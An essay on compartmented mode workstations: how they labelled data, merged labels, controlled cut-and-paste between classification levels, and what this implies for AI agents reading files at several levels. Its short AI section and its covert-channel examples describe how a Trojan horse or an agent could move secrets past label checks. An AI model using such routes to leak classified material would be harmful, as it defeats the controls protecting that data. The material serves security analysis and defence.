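# Cut-and-paste between security labels on compartmented mode workstations, and what it predicts for AI agents that read several classification levels at once

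## Several classification levels on one screen

A compartmented mode workstation (CMW) is a desktop computer that shows windows at several security classifications on one screen and checks every transfer of data between windows. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) specified the design in the 1980s, and Sun Microsystems, Digital, Hewlett-Packard and others sold versions in the 1990s. The designers had to decide how to classify a document that combines material from different levels, and who may later lower its classification. Anyone who lets an AI agent read files from several levels has to make the same two decisions.

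### One machine per network

Intelligence analysts write from reports on separate networks, each of which carries material up to a fixed classification level. The simplest way to keep the levels apart is to give every network its own computer. In Route Fifty's *Groundbreaking SecureView empowers intell analysts, protects data* (2013), John Woodruff, a program manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory, recalls analysts with six to eight computers on one desk, each on a different network. His account is good evidence of the kind of problem analysts had, but the article is about a later product and appeared some twenty years after the first CMWs went on sale, so it is only weak evidence of how many computers were on a desk in 1985.

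Secure switches reduced the clutter by letting one keyboard and screen serve several computers, but the screen showed only one level at a time. An analyst who wanted to check a Secret map against a Top Secret report had to switch between them and remember the details.

A single computer could also handle different levels at different times, which the US National Computer Security Center's *Glossary of Computer Security Terms* (1988) calls periods processing. Operators must purge the machine between periods if the next users hold different authorizations. Alternatively, an agency could run everything on one machine at the level of the most sensitive item there. The machine's output then carries what the glossary calls a default classification, the highest of anything the system is processing, until someone reviews it. If the machine is also processing Top Secret material, a Secret paragraph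 comes out labeled Top Secret, and colleagues with only a Secret clearance can no longer read it.

George Liddle, who managed Hewlett-Packard's secure computing program, says in Nextgov's *Compartmented Mode Workstations still in demand for secure applications* (1996) that all the windows on a secure workstation had to sit at one level unless it was a CMW. Liddle was selling CMWs, but his claim is technical and easy to check. The DOD MLS program's *MLS Tools* (1995), a Pentagon list of multilevel security products, describes a CMW called the Operations/Intelligence Workstation. It connected to a Top Secret network and a Secret one at the same time, because intelligence staff typically worked on the first and operations staff on the second, and a user with a Top Secret clearance could view both at once.

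### Labels and dominance

A classification is a rank: Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. A clearance is a person's authorization to see material up to a given rank. Agencies also sort sensitive material into compartments, which are categories of information that require their own access approval in addition to a clearance. A sensitivity label combines a classification with any compartments, and the computer uses it to decide who and what may read or write an object.

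Take two invented compartments, HARBOR for reports from human sources and LANTERN for satellite pictures, and four labels:

- Secret, with no compartments
- Top Secret HARBOR
- Top Secret LANTERN
- Top Secret HARBOR LANTERN

One label dominates another if its classification is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments. If a label is written as a pair (c, K), where c is the classification and K is the set of compartments, then (c₂, K₂) dominates (c₁, K₁) exactly when c₂ ≥ c₁ and K₁ ⊆ K₂. The last label on the list dominates the other three, and all of the Top Secret labels dominate plain Secret. Top Secret HARBOR and Top Secret LANTERN are incomparable because each has a compartment that the other lacks. A higher classification doesn't make up for a missing compartment, so Top Secret with no compartments does not dominate Secret HARBOR.

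Sun Microsystems' *Compartmented Mode Workstation Labeling* (1997) is a reissue of a DIA document by John Woodward of MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor to the US government. It describes CMWs that store each label as a whole number for the classification and a string of bits for the compartments, with up to 256 classifications and 128 compartment bits. To test dominance, the machine compares the two classification numbers and then checks that every bit set to 1 in the lower label is also 1 in the higher one. The manual requires the dominating classification to be "greater than" the other, but it also says every label dominates itself, which is true only under the glossary's "greater than or equal to".

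A first answer is that merged material should carry the join of its sources' labels, which is the lowest label that dominates them all. The join has the highest classification among the sources and all of their compartments. For example, the join of Top Secret HARBOR and Top Secret LANTERN is Top Secret HARBOR LANTERN. An analyst approved only for HARBOR cannot open a report with that label, even if nine tenths of it came from HARBOR files.

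The join can also be too low. *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (Neumann, 2024), a retrospective by a veteran of the field, includes the observation that sensitive information often results from combining less secret information. Ten Secret reports on ship movements may together reveal a Top Secret plan, but the join of ten Secret labels is still Secret. Steve Lipner, who led one of the most ambitious attempts at a multilevel system in the 1980s, comments there that the problem is difficult and perhaps impossible to handle in a structured or automated way. A rule that uses only labels cannot detect the problem, because labels do not record what the reports reveal together.

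### No read up, no write down

In *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), Bell and LaPadula began publishing the mathematical model that most later work on classified computing builds on. The model's two best-known rules govern how a subject (a program running for a user) may access an object (such as a file or window). A subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's (no read up), and may write to it only if the object's label dominates the subject's (no write down).

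The first rule carries over the practice of paper files, as lecture slides from Portland State University (2008) point out, but it does not cover writing, so the model needs the second. Suppose an analyst has a Top Secret HARBOR window and a Secret window open, and copies a sentence from the first into the second. The program that copies the sentence has read from the HARBOR window, so by the first rule its own label must be at least Top Secret HARBOR. Writing to the Secret window then breaks the second rule, because Secret does not dominate Top Secret HARBOR. The rules allow the analyst to copy Secret text into the Top Secret window, but they forbid copying in either direction between a HARBOR window and a LANTERN window at the same rank.

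The rules depend only on the windows' labels, so if the analyst copies a public weather forecast out of the Top Secret window, that is still a write down. A workstation that allowed no exceptions would be of little use to people whose job is to pass findings on, so CMWs routed such copies through a trusted program, the Selection Manager, which could ask the user to confirm.

The no-write-down rule is strict even though the government has already vetted the analyst, because it is aimed at the analyst's software. A word processor running at Top Secret might contain a Trojan horse, hidden instructions that copy whatever the program reads into a file that anyone can open. The rule defeats that attack even if nobody finds the hidden code. It does not stop the analyst from leaking secrets. Tom Van Vleck, who worked on the early secure operating system Multics, remarks in Neumann's report that a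 person can memorize a secret, log out, log in again as unclassified and type whatever they remember. Van Vleck calls this a big hole, and allows that the authorities may close it by choosing carefully whom they clear. The system does rely on background checks to deal with people, and uses labels to control programs.

Defense organizations accept the inconvenience because they cannot easily repair a leak. A business can put a price on a lost secret and limit its spending on protection to match. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* contrasts business secrets with stealth aircraft and surveillance systems, which stop working once the other side knows what to look for. Their owners may learn of the weakness only after a military or diplomatic disaster.

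### Compartmented mode and multilevel mode

How much an agency must trust a computer depends on who uses it. The National Computer Security Center distinguishes four modes of operation by the users' clearances, formal access approvals and need-to-know.

| Mode | Clearance | Formal access approval | Need-to-know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | Every user, for everything on the system | Every user, for everything | Every user, for everything |
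| System-high | Every user, for everything | Every user, for everything | Each user, for some of it |
| Compartmented | Every user, for the most restricted material | Each user, only for what that user is to see | Each user, only for what that user is to see |
| Multilevel | Some users lack clearance for part of the material | Each user, only for what that user is to see | Each user, only for what that user is to see |

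In compartmented mode, every user has passed the background check for the highest level on the machine, but some lack approval for particular compartments. In multilevel mode, some users have not passed that check. If the labels fail on a compartmented system, a HARBOR report reaches somebody who has a Top Secret clearance but no approval for HARBOR. On a multilevel system, the same failure may expose the report to somebody with a Secret clearance or none. The compartmented failure is enough less serious that an agency could accept a less thoroughly proven machine for that mode. Neumann accordingly describes CMWs as a compromise forced by the difficulty of full multilevel security.

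A mode describes both a machine and its users, so a product with "compartmented mode" in its name could run in either mode. The DOD MLS program also listed a CMW called the Two-Level Workstation. People cleared for only the lower of its two networks were allowed to use it, which makes it multilevel operation by the glossary's definitions.

### Where the workstations came from

By the mid-1980s commercial workstations could do far more than the terminals attached to the DIA's intelligence data systems, but the agency had no secure way to connect the workstations. *Compartmented Model Workstation* (Cummings, Fullan and colleagues, 1987) describes a project that began at the DIA's request to address this. One group wrote security requirements, and a development team tried to implement each one on a prototype as it appeared. The aim was to show that every requirement could be implemented in an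 operationally useful way, and to learn how secure a commercial machine could be made by adding to it. The team found a workable approach to every requirement. It could also run off-the-shelf programs as the unmodified binaries that vendors shipped, which mattered because analysts wanted the commercial software as much as the hardware.

*Compartmented mode workstation* (Berger, Picciotto and colleagues, 1990) describes the same MITRE prototype more fully. It stresses that a trusted window manager let a user work at several levels and showed the security information without getting much in the way, and that every object carried two labels. The sensitivity label governed access, and the information label was an advisory description of the data actually present. Both papers show that the prototype could be built, but the judgment that it was convenient to use comes from the people who built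 it.

In 1991 the DIA issued its evaluation criteria, the minimum security requirements for accrediting a workstation in compartmented mode. It also gave vendors standard labelling software, because the intelligence agencies expected to buy many CMWs from different companies and needed each label to mean the same thing on all of them.

At least one company, SecureWare, had not waited. A product bulletin of June 1990, which survives as a copy on a hobbyists' forum under the title *SecureWare Compartmented Mode Workstation Plus*, lists the company's version 1.0 as a candidate for class B1. That is the lowest class requiring labels on data in the Orange Book, the Pentagon's 1985 scale for grading secure systems. Sun followed with a CMW edition of its SunOS operating system, using label conventions licensed from SecureWare. An undated Tech Monitor report on the announcement gives a price of $3,000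 per licence. By 1996 Sun's list price was $995, according to Nextgov, which counted five major vendors (Hewlett-Packard, the Santa Cruz Operation, Digital, Sun and IBM). Harris, one of the original developers, had already left the market, and the DIA had dropped its support for the programme.

### The same position inside a language model

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works on a task over many steps. It opens files, runs searches, calls other software and writes results. The model's output at each step determines what happens next. The context window is all the text the model takes into account when producing its next output: the user's request, the documents opened so far, the results from other software, and the model's own earlier output.

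Suppose an agency gives such an agent the analyst's job. The agent opens a Secret file and a Top Secret HARBOR file, and both are now in a mixed-level context window, one that holds material from more than one security label. Its instructions are to put a summary in a folder that Secret readers can open. The analyst at the CMW was in the same position, with access to material at several labels but required to write at one. Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, the agent must run at Top Secret HARBOR or above to read both files, and at that level it may not write to the Secret folder at all, even if every sentence of the summary came from the Secret file.

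On the workstation, the HARBOR text and the Secret text stayed in separate windows until the analyst copied something, and trusted software could intercept and check that copy. A context window has no such step to intercept, because any word the model produces may depend on any word it has taken in, including words it never repeats. In Van Vleck's loophole, a person with a clearance remembers a secret and retypes it. The model can likewise restate what it has read in new words, but it is software, which the second rule was written to guard against. The CMW's designers met a milder version of the mixing problem inside a single window, once text from two sources sat in the same file, and they used the information label to address it.

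## The second label that rose when data were merged

On a CMW, the sensitivity label governed access and stayed the same unless someone with a special privilege changed it. The information label described the data inside a file, window or running program. It began at Unclassified, because a new file is empty, and the system raised it as more sensitive data came in.

Suppose an analyst working at Top Secret HARBOR LANTERN creates a report and copies a Secret cable into it. The report's sensitivity label is Top Secret HARBOR LANTERN from the start, but its information label is only Secret.

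Like a sensitivity label, an information label contains a classification and compartments. It can also contain markings, which are handling instructions such as NOFORN (do not release to foreign nationals) or ORCON (the originator controls who else gets the data). The sensitivity label must dominate the classification and compartments in the information label, so the information label can never rise above the level at which the system protects the object.

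### The case against a single label

John Woodward, the MITRE researcher who wrote the DIA's labelling manual, published *Exploiting the Dual Nature of Sensitivity Labels* at a security conference in April 1987 (dblp, *8th S&P 1987*). In a position paper of May 1990, printed in Nazario's *Security Labels for Open Systems* (1990), he argues for the second label. He writes that national policy is meant to keep classified information from people without access and also to avoid classifying it higher than necessary. Sensitivity labels can serve the first aim at the expense of the second. That matters to intelligence agencies because their reports are of little use unless people outside the agencies can read them.

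In the simplest case, a program running at Secret copies a Confidential file, and the no-write-down rule makes the copy Secret, although every word in it is Confidential. The same happens with any program that reads files and creates new ones.

The analyst also has to choose a sensitivity label before starting work. If the label is too low, the analyst cannot open some of the sources and may have to log in again at a higher level. If it is too high, the finished report is overclassified and someone has to downgrade it. The right label is hard to work out by then, because the report may draw on many sources.

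Woodward's solution is to let the analyst work at the highest level available while the machine tracks what goes into the report. In his example, an analyst has a Top Secret clearance and approval for compartments A, B and C, but finds nothing useful in C. The report's sensitivity label is Top Secret A B C, because the analyst could have included anything up to that level. Its information label has codewords for A and B only, so the analyst can see that Top Secret A B would probably be enough. Woodward calls the information label a "downgrading hypothesis". A person still decides whether to downgrade the report, but does not have to reconstruct its history.

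Markings were a separate problem. An agency could treat NOFORN as a compartment and give it to every US citizen and no foreigner. But the originator of a NOFORN file is entitled to make an exception for a particular foreigner, and compartments can't express that well. Removing the compartment from the file opens it to all foreigners, and giving the compartment to the one foreigner opens every other NOFORN file to that person. Woodward also considers a separate compartment for every exception, but the machine might run out of compartments, and an administrator would have to keep track of them all. Other markings, including some codewords, have nothing to do with access, so making them compartments would force analysts to keep changing levels to get the right words on a page.

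The last problem Woodward describes arises on networks. A highly trusted machine may receive a file labeled Confidential from a less trusted machine that also handles Secret data. It has to protect the file as Secret, because the less trusted machine may have mislabeled it. If the file has only one label, the original Confidential is lost. A second label lets the receiving machine set the sensitivity label to Secret and keep Confidential as the information label.

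In *Dual labels revisited*, Graubart (1988) had already argued that markings belong in a separate label and that fitting them into sensitivity labels is harder than it looks. Graubart also worked at MITRE, which built the prototype. The arguments about compartments are easy to check and seem right, but neither author was impartial about whether a second label was worth the trouble.

### How the machine combined two labels

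The DIA's encodings document (DDS-2600-6216-93), which Sun Microsystems reissued, gives the rule for merging data with different information labels. The machine takes the higher of the two classifications. It then combines the compartment bits with a bitwise OR, so that each bit of the result is 1 if that bit is 1 in either source, and does the same with the marking bits. For labels with classification c, compartment bits K and marking bits M:

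(c₁, K₁, M₁) + (c₂, K₂, M₂) = (max(c₁, c₂), K₁ OR K₂, M₁ OR M₂)

The document's own example looks like this:

| | Compartments | Markings |
|---|---|---|
| First information label | 10100000 | 00001111 |
| Second information label | 11010001 | 11000000 |
| Merged data | 11110001 | 11001111 |

The third compartment bit from the left is 1 only in the first label, and the fourth is 1 only in the second. Both are 1 in the result. The fifth, sixth and seventh stay 0 because they are 0 in both source labels. This is the same join as before, extended to cover markings.

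Each site had an encodings file that assigned a bit pattern to every word, so that people could read labels as words. In the simplest case, a word has one bit of its own, and merging two such words gives a label with both. Patterns can also overlap to form a ranking. In the sample file reproduced in Oracle's *Annotated Sample Encodings*, the codeword alpha3 uses marking bit 0, alpha2 uses bits 0 and 1, and alpha1 uses bits 0 to 2 (all three also share some other bits). Merging alpha3 data with alpha1 data gives the pattern for alpha1, so the label shows only alpha1, the higher codeword.

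### Permissions that both sources must grant

An OR works well for restrictions, because a mixture should be restricted if either source is. It would be dangerous for permissions, because if one report is releasable to an ally and another isn't, an ordinary OR would mark the mixture as releasable when it must not go to the ally.

The DIA's scheme handles permissions by reversing the meaning of some bits. In what the manual calls an inverse word, a 0 means the word is present and a 1 means it is absent, so the word survives the OR only if both sources have it.

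In the sample file, compartment bit 4 stands for release to a first country (REL CNTRY1) and bit 5 for release to a second (REL CNTRY2). Suppose an analyst merges a Secret report that both countries may see with a Secret report that only the first may see:

| | Label in words | Bit 4 | Bit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Secret REL CNTRY1/CNTRY2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second report | Secret REL CNTRY1 | 0 | 1 |
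| Merged report | Secret REL CNTRY1 | 0 | 1 |

If the analyst then adds a paragraph labeled Secret REL CNTRY2, whose bits are 1 and 0, both bits of the merged label become 1. The report is now plain Secret and can't be released to either country, even though each paragraph could be released to at least one of them.

Unclassified labels have both bits set to 0, since anyone may see unclassified data. Adding a newspaper article to a Secret REL CNTRY1 report therefore does not remove the permission. At Confidential and above, the bits start at 1, and a report is not releasable until someone adds the permission.

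Some words use both ordinary and inverse bits, so merging data can produce a word that neither source had. For example, when Secret data with the sample codeword bravo4 are merged with plain Secret data, the codeword becomes bravo2. The data keep bravo4 only when merged with more bravo4 data.

Inverse bits could also cause administrators to mislabel existing files. Oracle's *Using Initial Compartments and Markings to Specify Inverse Compartment and Marking Bits* (2017), a chapter of the same manual, describes a site that has never used marking bit 12, so the bit is 0 in every stored label. The site later decides that a 0 there will mean REL CNTRY4. Every file on its disks and backup tapes is now marked as releasable to a fourth country, and someone has to relabel them all. To avoid this, the administrator has to reserve a range of spare bits on the first day and set their initial value to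 1. The sample file reserves bits 100 to 127.

### Floating in use

The DIA's manual uses the term "floating" for the automatic rise of an information label, which could happen at every read and write. When a program tried to read a file, the machine first compared their sensitivity labels. If those permitted the read, the machine combined their information labels, and the result became the program's new information label. When the program wrote to a file, the machine also combined their information labels, but the result became the file's new information label.

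Here is how the rule applies to an analyst who opens an editor at Top Secret HARBOR LANTERN and starts a new report:

| Step | Editor's information label | Report's information label |
|---|---|---|
| Open the editor and create the report | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| Read a Secret cable | Secret | Unclassified |
| Save a paragraph about the cable | Secret | Secret |
| Read a Top Secret HARBOR file | Top Secret HARBOR | Secret |
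| Save a sentence about the weather | Top Secret HARBOR | Top Secret HARBOR |

The editor and the report both have the sensitivity label Top Secret HARBOR LANTERN throughout. The report's final information label is Top Secret HARBOR, which correctly shows that no LANTERN material went in. The report is about a Secret cable and the weather, but it gets this higher label because the machine cannot detect whether the analyst's last sentence drew on the HARBOR file.

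Sun Microsystems' *Trusted Solaris User's Guide* (1997) describes the same behavior from the user's side. Pasting a paragraph from a Secret document into an Unclassified one raises the second document's information label to Secret. Editing an Unclassified document also raises its label to Secret if the user's own information label is Secret, since the edit may have made the document more sensitive. Depending on the configuration, the system could show a dialog box before a paste and let the user set the correct information label. Window titles could show both labels, with the sensitivity label in square brackets. Sites could hide information labels or not use them at all.

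Williams (1992), in *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems*, written for the National Computer Security Center, gives two reasons for caution about having only one label and letting it float. A program's label might float above the clearance of the person using it, so the system needs a fixed ceiling anyway. Most floating schemes also create a covert channel, a path for data that the access rules do not control. For example, a Trojan horse that has read a secret could signal a 1 by writing to a file, which raises that file's label, and a 0 by leaving another file alone. An accomplice program at a lower level could then recover the secret by checking which files it can still open.

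The CMW kept the sensitivity label fixed and let only the information label rise when data were merged. Williams notes that the covert channel still exists in this design but can only lead to wrong information labels, not to a breach of the access rules. An accomplice program might read a HARBOR secret from the pattern of raised labels and save it in a file whose information label is still Unclassified. The file's sensitivity label would be as high as before, so a person without HARBOR approval still could not open it.

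That reassurance holds only until somebody downgrades the file. If the analyst uses the information label to choose the new sensitivity label, as Woodward proposed, then software that can falsify the information label can influence the sensitivity label too. This is an inference from how the two labels worked together, and nobody is known to have carried out such an attack. Still, it means that an information label was only as reliable as the programs that had handled the data.

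Floating had other possible uses because it leaves a trace of where data have been. In the paper in Nazario, Woodward suggests giving a program downloaded from a bulletin board an information label with a unique marking. Any file that the program secretly modified would pick up the marking, and a regular scan could find the marking. This would detect a virus after the fact but would not stop it.

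The information label on a CMW never blocked anything, but Williams shows that a floating label can also control access, using a rule that Brewer and Nash had formulated for stock market analysts. An analyst who has seen inside information from one company may not then do business with that company's competitors. Williams treats each company as a compartment and gives every analyst an information label that starts out empty. Whenever the analyst reads a company's data, the system adds that company to the label, and it refuses any read that would put two competitors on the label.

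### Label creep

A bitwise OR can turn a 0 into a 1, but never a 1 into a 0. Once an editor has read one Top Secret HARBOR line, the machine gives everything the editor writes afterwards at least that label. Deleting the line from the report doesn't help, because merging never lowers a label. One line raises the label as much as a hundred pages would. Combined labels therefore tend to rise until they overstate the sensitivity of the data, which is known as label creep.

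Creep gets worse as the number of sources grows. Suppose that one file in twenty carries LANTERN and an analyst opens files at random in the same program. The chance that the program's label is still free of LANTERN after n files is 0.95ⁿ, or about 60% after ten files and 8% after fifty. Permissions disappear the same way. If nine files in ten are releasable to an ally, a report that draws on twenty of them has only a 12% chance of keeping the permission. Real analysts don't choose files at random, so the numbers are only an illustration, but opening another file can never make the label less restrictive.

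Woodward's example of the analyst with three compartments is less convincing once we account for creep. The analyst "found" nothing of use in compartment C, and the report's information label has no codeword from C. But if the analyst learned this by opening a C file in the program that was writing the report, then by Woodward's own rule the program's label would have picked up the codeword and passed it to the report at the next save. The example works if the analyst ruled out the C files without opening them, or read them in a separate program. Otherwise the information label records what the program has read, which can be much more than the analyst used.

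A new file or program began at Unclassified, and clearing an object reset its information label. A careful analyst could therefore open a fresh editor for each report and read doubtful sources elsewhere. But the analyst would then be doing some of the source tracking that the second label was supposed to take over.

Graubart claimed that information labels would ensure that data are properly labeled while the user stays at a single level. This is half right, because floating prevents a label from being too low, leaving aside covert channels and facts that become sensitive only in combination, but doesn't prevent it from being too high. In the worst case, the information label rises until it matches the sensitivity label. The report is then no more overclassified than it would have been with one label, but the analyst no longer has a guide to downgrading it.

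Williams suggests that some of this may be unavoidable, because controlling the flow of information conflicts with labeling it accurately. Some applications used thousands of categories, with complicated rules for combining them, and analysts often could not predict which sources they would need. Labels on single bytes or paragraphs would at least keep a sensitive line separate from the text around it. An AI agent that reads dozens of files into one context window is open to creep for the same reason as the editor. The OR rule makes creep certain on a CMW, but a rule in a manual doesn't show how far labels rose in everyday work.

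### Trusted Solaris 7 drops the information label

In 1990 Woodward listed five companies that were implementing information labels, including Sun. By the end of the decade Sun had dropped them. It announced the removal in the release notes for Trusted Solaris 7, which are now on the website of Oracle, Sun's later owner.

According to the transition guide, also from Oracle, every object in Trusted Solaris 7 still had a place for an information label, but its value was always ADMIN_LOW, the lowest label on the system. Programs could try to set a different value, but this had no effect. Information labels stopped floating and disappeared from window titles, and the audit log no longer recorded their changes. If a file arrived from an older machine with the information label Top Secret HARBOR, the system treated that label as ADMIN_LOW too, so the file lost its description but kept the same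 protection.

Neither document gives a reason for the removal, so any explanation is a guess. In a later note on future releases, Sun Microsystems says it kept the storage for information labels to preserve compatibility and might remove that as well. Creep may have made the labels too high to be useful. Some sites may never have turned them on, since Sun had already made them optional by 1997. Perhaps the most likely explanation is commercial. The DIA required information labels, while the Orange Book required only sensitivity labels, and the DIA had dropped its support for the CMW programme by 1996. After that, Sun had less reason to maintain a feature that affected every read and write. If so, the removal is little evidence of whether the analysts who used information labels found them helpful.

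The encodings file still had to contain an information label section after the feature was gone, although a later Oracle manual page describes the information label parts of the DIA's standard as obsolete. According to Oracle's *Trusted Solaris 8 Release Notes*, the system rejected a file without that section, and the workaround was to copy the sensitivity label section and rename it.

The change was most visible on printed pages, which Trusted Solaris 7 marked from the sensitivity label, where earlier releases had used the information label. An analyst who worked at Top Secret HARBOR LANTERN and drew only on HARBOR files now got pages marked with both compartments. Markings that had existed only in information labels no longer appeared in any label. One example was REL CNTRY3 in the sample file, for a country whose citizens received printouts but had no accounts on the system.

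## The rules for copying between windows

When an analyst pasted text into another window on a CMW, the text took on that window's sensitivity label. Pasting could therefore relabel a Top Secret sentence as Secret, so a trusted program called the Selection Manager controlled transfers between windows. Sun's manuals for Trusted Solaris 7 and 8 describe its rules closely enough to trace a paste from start to finish. They cover a late version, from after Sun had dropped the information label, and other vendors' machines may have differed in the details.

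### One paste from start to finish

The user's guide from Sun Microsystems has two text editors open on one screen. One is labeled CONFIDENTIAL A B and the other SECRET A B, where A and B are compartments. Copying a passage from the Confidential editor to the Secret one takes six steps:

1. The user highlights the passage with the left mouse button and clicks the middle button in the Secret window. The copy and paste commands in the menus do the same.
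2. The Selection Manager captures the transfer before the passage reaches the Secret editor.
3. It compares the labels of the two windows, and their owners.
4. The labels differ, so it checks whether the user's account has the authorization for this kind of transfer. If not, it blocks the paste.
5. If the account is authorized, a dialog box shows the details of the transfer.
6. The user clicks OK and the passage appears in the Secret editor, or clicks Cancel and nothing moves.

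The text editors contain no special code for this. According to Oracle's developer's guide, the Selection Manager intervenes whenever a user tries to move data between untrusted windows, whatever program is running in them. It can do so because the X Window System, the display software on Unix workstations, transfers a highlighted passage only when the user pastes it. The receiving program then requests the passage from the source program, and a trusted program can intercept that exchange.

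Interception works only if programs make the exchange in the expected way. Toth (2007), in *trusted X and cut&paste*, describes an attempt to build the same feature for Linux. In tests, the GNOME terminal program used the X protocol in ways that the older selection managers were not designed to handle, and Toth thought it unrealistic to patch every desktop program. These were one developer's early results, but they suggest that programs of the 1990s needed "no special code" and that later programs might.

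The text's new label is not always the join of the two windows' labels:

| Paste | Join of the two labels | Label the text receives |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIDENTIAL A B to SECRET A B | SECRET A B | SECRET A B |
| SECRET A B to CONFIDENTIAL A B | SECRET A B | CONFIDENTIAL A B |
| SECRET A to SECRET B | SECRET A B | SECRET B |

The destination's label equals the join of the two windows' labels only if it dominates the source's label. A downgrade, or a paste between windows with incomparable labels, gives the text a label that the join rule would not allow. So on a CMW, only an authorized user could lower a label, one paste at a time.

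### What the dialog box showed

Sun's guide lists the items in the dialog box but not the mistake each was meant to prevent. The mistakes in the right-hand column below are inferred from the items.

| Item in the dialog | What the user could catch |
|---|---|
| Why the transfer needs confirmation | A downgrade that the user took for an upgrade |
| Label and owner of the source | Text from a more sensitive window than the user thought |
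| Label and owner of the destination | A click in the wrong window |
| Type of the data and of the target | A picture or formatted object instead of plain text |
| Size in bytes | A selection much longer than the passage the user meant to copy |
| The data, as text or in hexadecimal | The wrong passage, or characters that do not show up on screen |
| Time left to confirm | Nothing directly, but it reminds the user that a transfer is waiting |

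The size and the view of the data help guard against hostile software as well as slips. The source program supplies the passage when the receiving program asks for it, so a Trojan horse in an editor could highlight one sentence and hand over another. The user would not notice this in the editor, but has a chance to see it in the dialog, which belongs to the Selection Manager. Viewing the data in hexadecimal, which prints each byte as a pair of digits or letters, would also expose a message hidden in a string of spaces or control characters, though not one hidden in the choice of ordinary words.

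All of this depended on the user reading the data. It appeared in a scrolling field, so a long passage did not fit on one screen, and the user could hide it by choosing "None". The site decided whether to use the timer and how long it ran. In Trusted Extensions, the later Sun product that took over these rules, Oracle says the user has 120 seconds. At 250 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 500 words, which is too few to check a ten-page paste.

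The dialog also showed the source window's label, not the passage's. When an analyst copied a public weather forecast from a Top Secret window, it showed a downgrade from Top Secret, and the analyst had to remember where the forecast came from. The information label on earlier machines might have helped.

### Which pastes needed an authorization

An authorization is a right that an administrator gives to particular accounts. The Trusted Solaris 8 administrator's guide from Oracle sets out which ones a user needed, with separate rules for passages copied between windows and for whole files moved between File Manager windows:

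| Labels | Owner | To paste a passage | To move a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | None | None |
| Upgrade | Same | Paste to an upgraded window | Upgrade file label |
| Downgrade | Same | Paste to a downgraded window | Downgrade file label |
| Upgrade | Different | Paste to an upgraded window, and act as file owner | Upgrade file label, and act as file owner |
| Downgrade | Different | Paste to a downgraded window, and act as file owner | Downgrade file label, and act as file owner |

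An ordinary user could copy only between windows with the same label and owner. Pasting passages between labels and relabeling files required separate authorizations, so a site could let an analyst paste a few sentences into a lower window without letting them relabel a whole file. A site could also allow upgrades and forbid downgrades.

The rule about owners can apply even on a desktop machine with one user, because that person could take on an administrative role, such as security administrator, and work in a separate workspace under that role's account. Windows belonging to two accounts could then be open at once. Oracle's table for Trusted Extensions no longer lists the extra authorization to act as the owner, only the one to upgrade or downgrade.

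The table has no row for pastes between incomparable labels, such as from a HARBOR window to a LANTERN window at the same rank. The other rows suggest that such a paste should require at least the authorization to downgrade. An analyst could get the same result in two steps, by pasting from the HARBOR window into a HARBOR LANTERN window, which is an upgrade, and from there into the LANTERN window, which is a downgrade. If the direct paste didn't require that authorization, a user without it could avoid the downgrade rule by skipping the middle window.

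Dragging a highlighted passage from one window to another was more restricted than pasting it. Both windows had to have the same label and the same owner, and no authorization could override this. An authorized user could, however, drag files to a new label. Oracle does not explain the stricter rule for passages. Perhaps the designers thought users could too easily drag a passage by accident, by releasing the mouse button over the wrong window. The rule inconvenienced users little, because they could still copy and paste the same passage.

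### Why upgrades needed one too

Copying Confidential text into a Secret window breaks neither of the Bell-LaPadula rules, yet Sun required an authorization and a confirmation for upgrades as well as downgrades. The manuals give no reason, but at least three are possible.

Pasting a Confidential passage into a Secret document can overclassify it, and bringing it back down requires the authorization to downgrade. If the user cut the passage instead of copying it, readers with only a Confidential clearance lose access to it. The pasted text may also be harmful. If a user pastes a line into a command window, the machine may run it as a command, so hostile software at Confidential could use a careless paste to get its instructions carried out at Secret.

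Neither of these fully explains the rule, because the user could also get the text into the Secret window without an authorization to upgrade. A program running at Secret may read Confidential files, so the user could save the passage at Confidential, open the file in the Secret editor and copy it from there.

The third reason, which does not have this weakness, is that a paste is an exchange between two programs. In an upgrade, the text moves up, which is permitted, but the request for it travels down, from the program in the Secret window to the one in the Confidential window. A Trojan horse in the Secret program could use the timing or form of its requests to send a secret down. Reading a file involves no such exchange with a program at the lower level. The risk from these requests is probably the best security argument for the rule, but Sun may simply have wanted each site to decide about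 any change of label.

### What Sun expected to be routine

A site could turn off some of the confirmations by editing a file called sel_config. It had one line for each way in which the labels of two windows could differ. Sun Microsystems' *sel_config* (2007), the manual page for the later version of the file, defines the three settings, and an earlier edition on the site of Oracle describes the comparison in almost the same words. The settings that Sun shipped with Trusted Solaris 7 appear in Oracle's *Trusted Solaris 管理の手順*, the Japanese edition of the administrator's procedures, which prints the file in its original English:

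| Setting | Meaning | Confirm automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| upgradesl | The destination's label is higher than the source's | No |
| downgradesl | The destination's label is lower | No |
| disjointsl | Neither label dominates the other | No |

Changing a "no" to a "yes" removed the dialog, but the system still checked the user's account. According to a comment in the file, the user "must still have proper authorizations". Only someone in the security administrator role could make the change, which took effect at the next login.

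The settings were coarse. A site that wanted to skip the dialog for pastes from Secret to Confidential also had to skip it for pastes from Top Secret to Unclassified, because both are downgrades. The settings could not vary by user, compartment or passage length. Trusted Extensions added an authorization that let an administrator choose which users could change labels without seeing the dialog.

The second part of sel_config dealt with a nuisance. As Sun's manual page explains, one action by the user can cause several flows of information between the two windows. Before asking for the text, the receiving program may ask what formats the source can supply and how long the selection is. If every one of these questions had brought up its own dialog, a single paste might have needed three or four clicks on OK, and users would soon have clicked without reading. Sun therefore shipped the file with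 automatic replies turned on for four types of request:

- TARGETS, the list of formats that the source window can supply
- LENGTH, the size of the selection in bytes
- Pixel Sets, which the system used for animation while the user dragged something
- Type Of Monitor, which served the same purpose

By default, Sun's machine could answer questions about the data automatically, but a person had to confirm any change to the text's label. This applied to upgrades as well as downgrades, even though upgrades are much less dangerous.

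The automatic replies also carried some risk. The length of a selection is information about the source window, and a Trojan horse in a Top Secret editor could use that length to encode a number. Each paste the user started might then carry the number to a lower window before the user could click Cancel. This attack is theoretical, and stealing a document this way would be slow.

### Logging the text itself

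The Selection Manager also wrote a record of each transfer to the machine's audit log, if the site had switched on auditing for that event. According to Oracle's audit manual, the record held a header with the date and time, the user's identity, one sensitivity label, and whether the transfer succeeded. It did not include the pasted text or a second label, although every upgrade or downgrade involves two labels.

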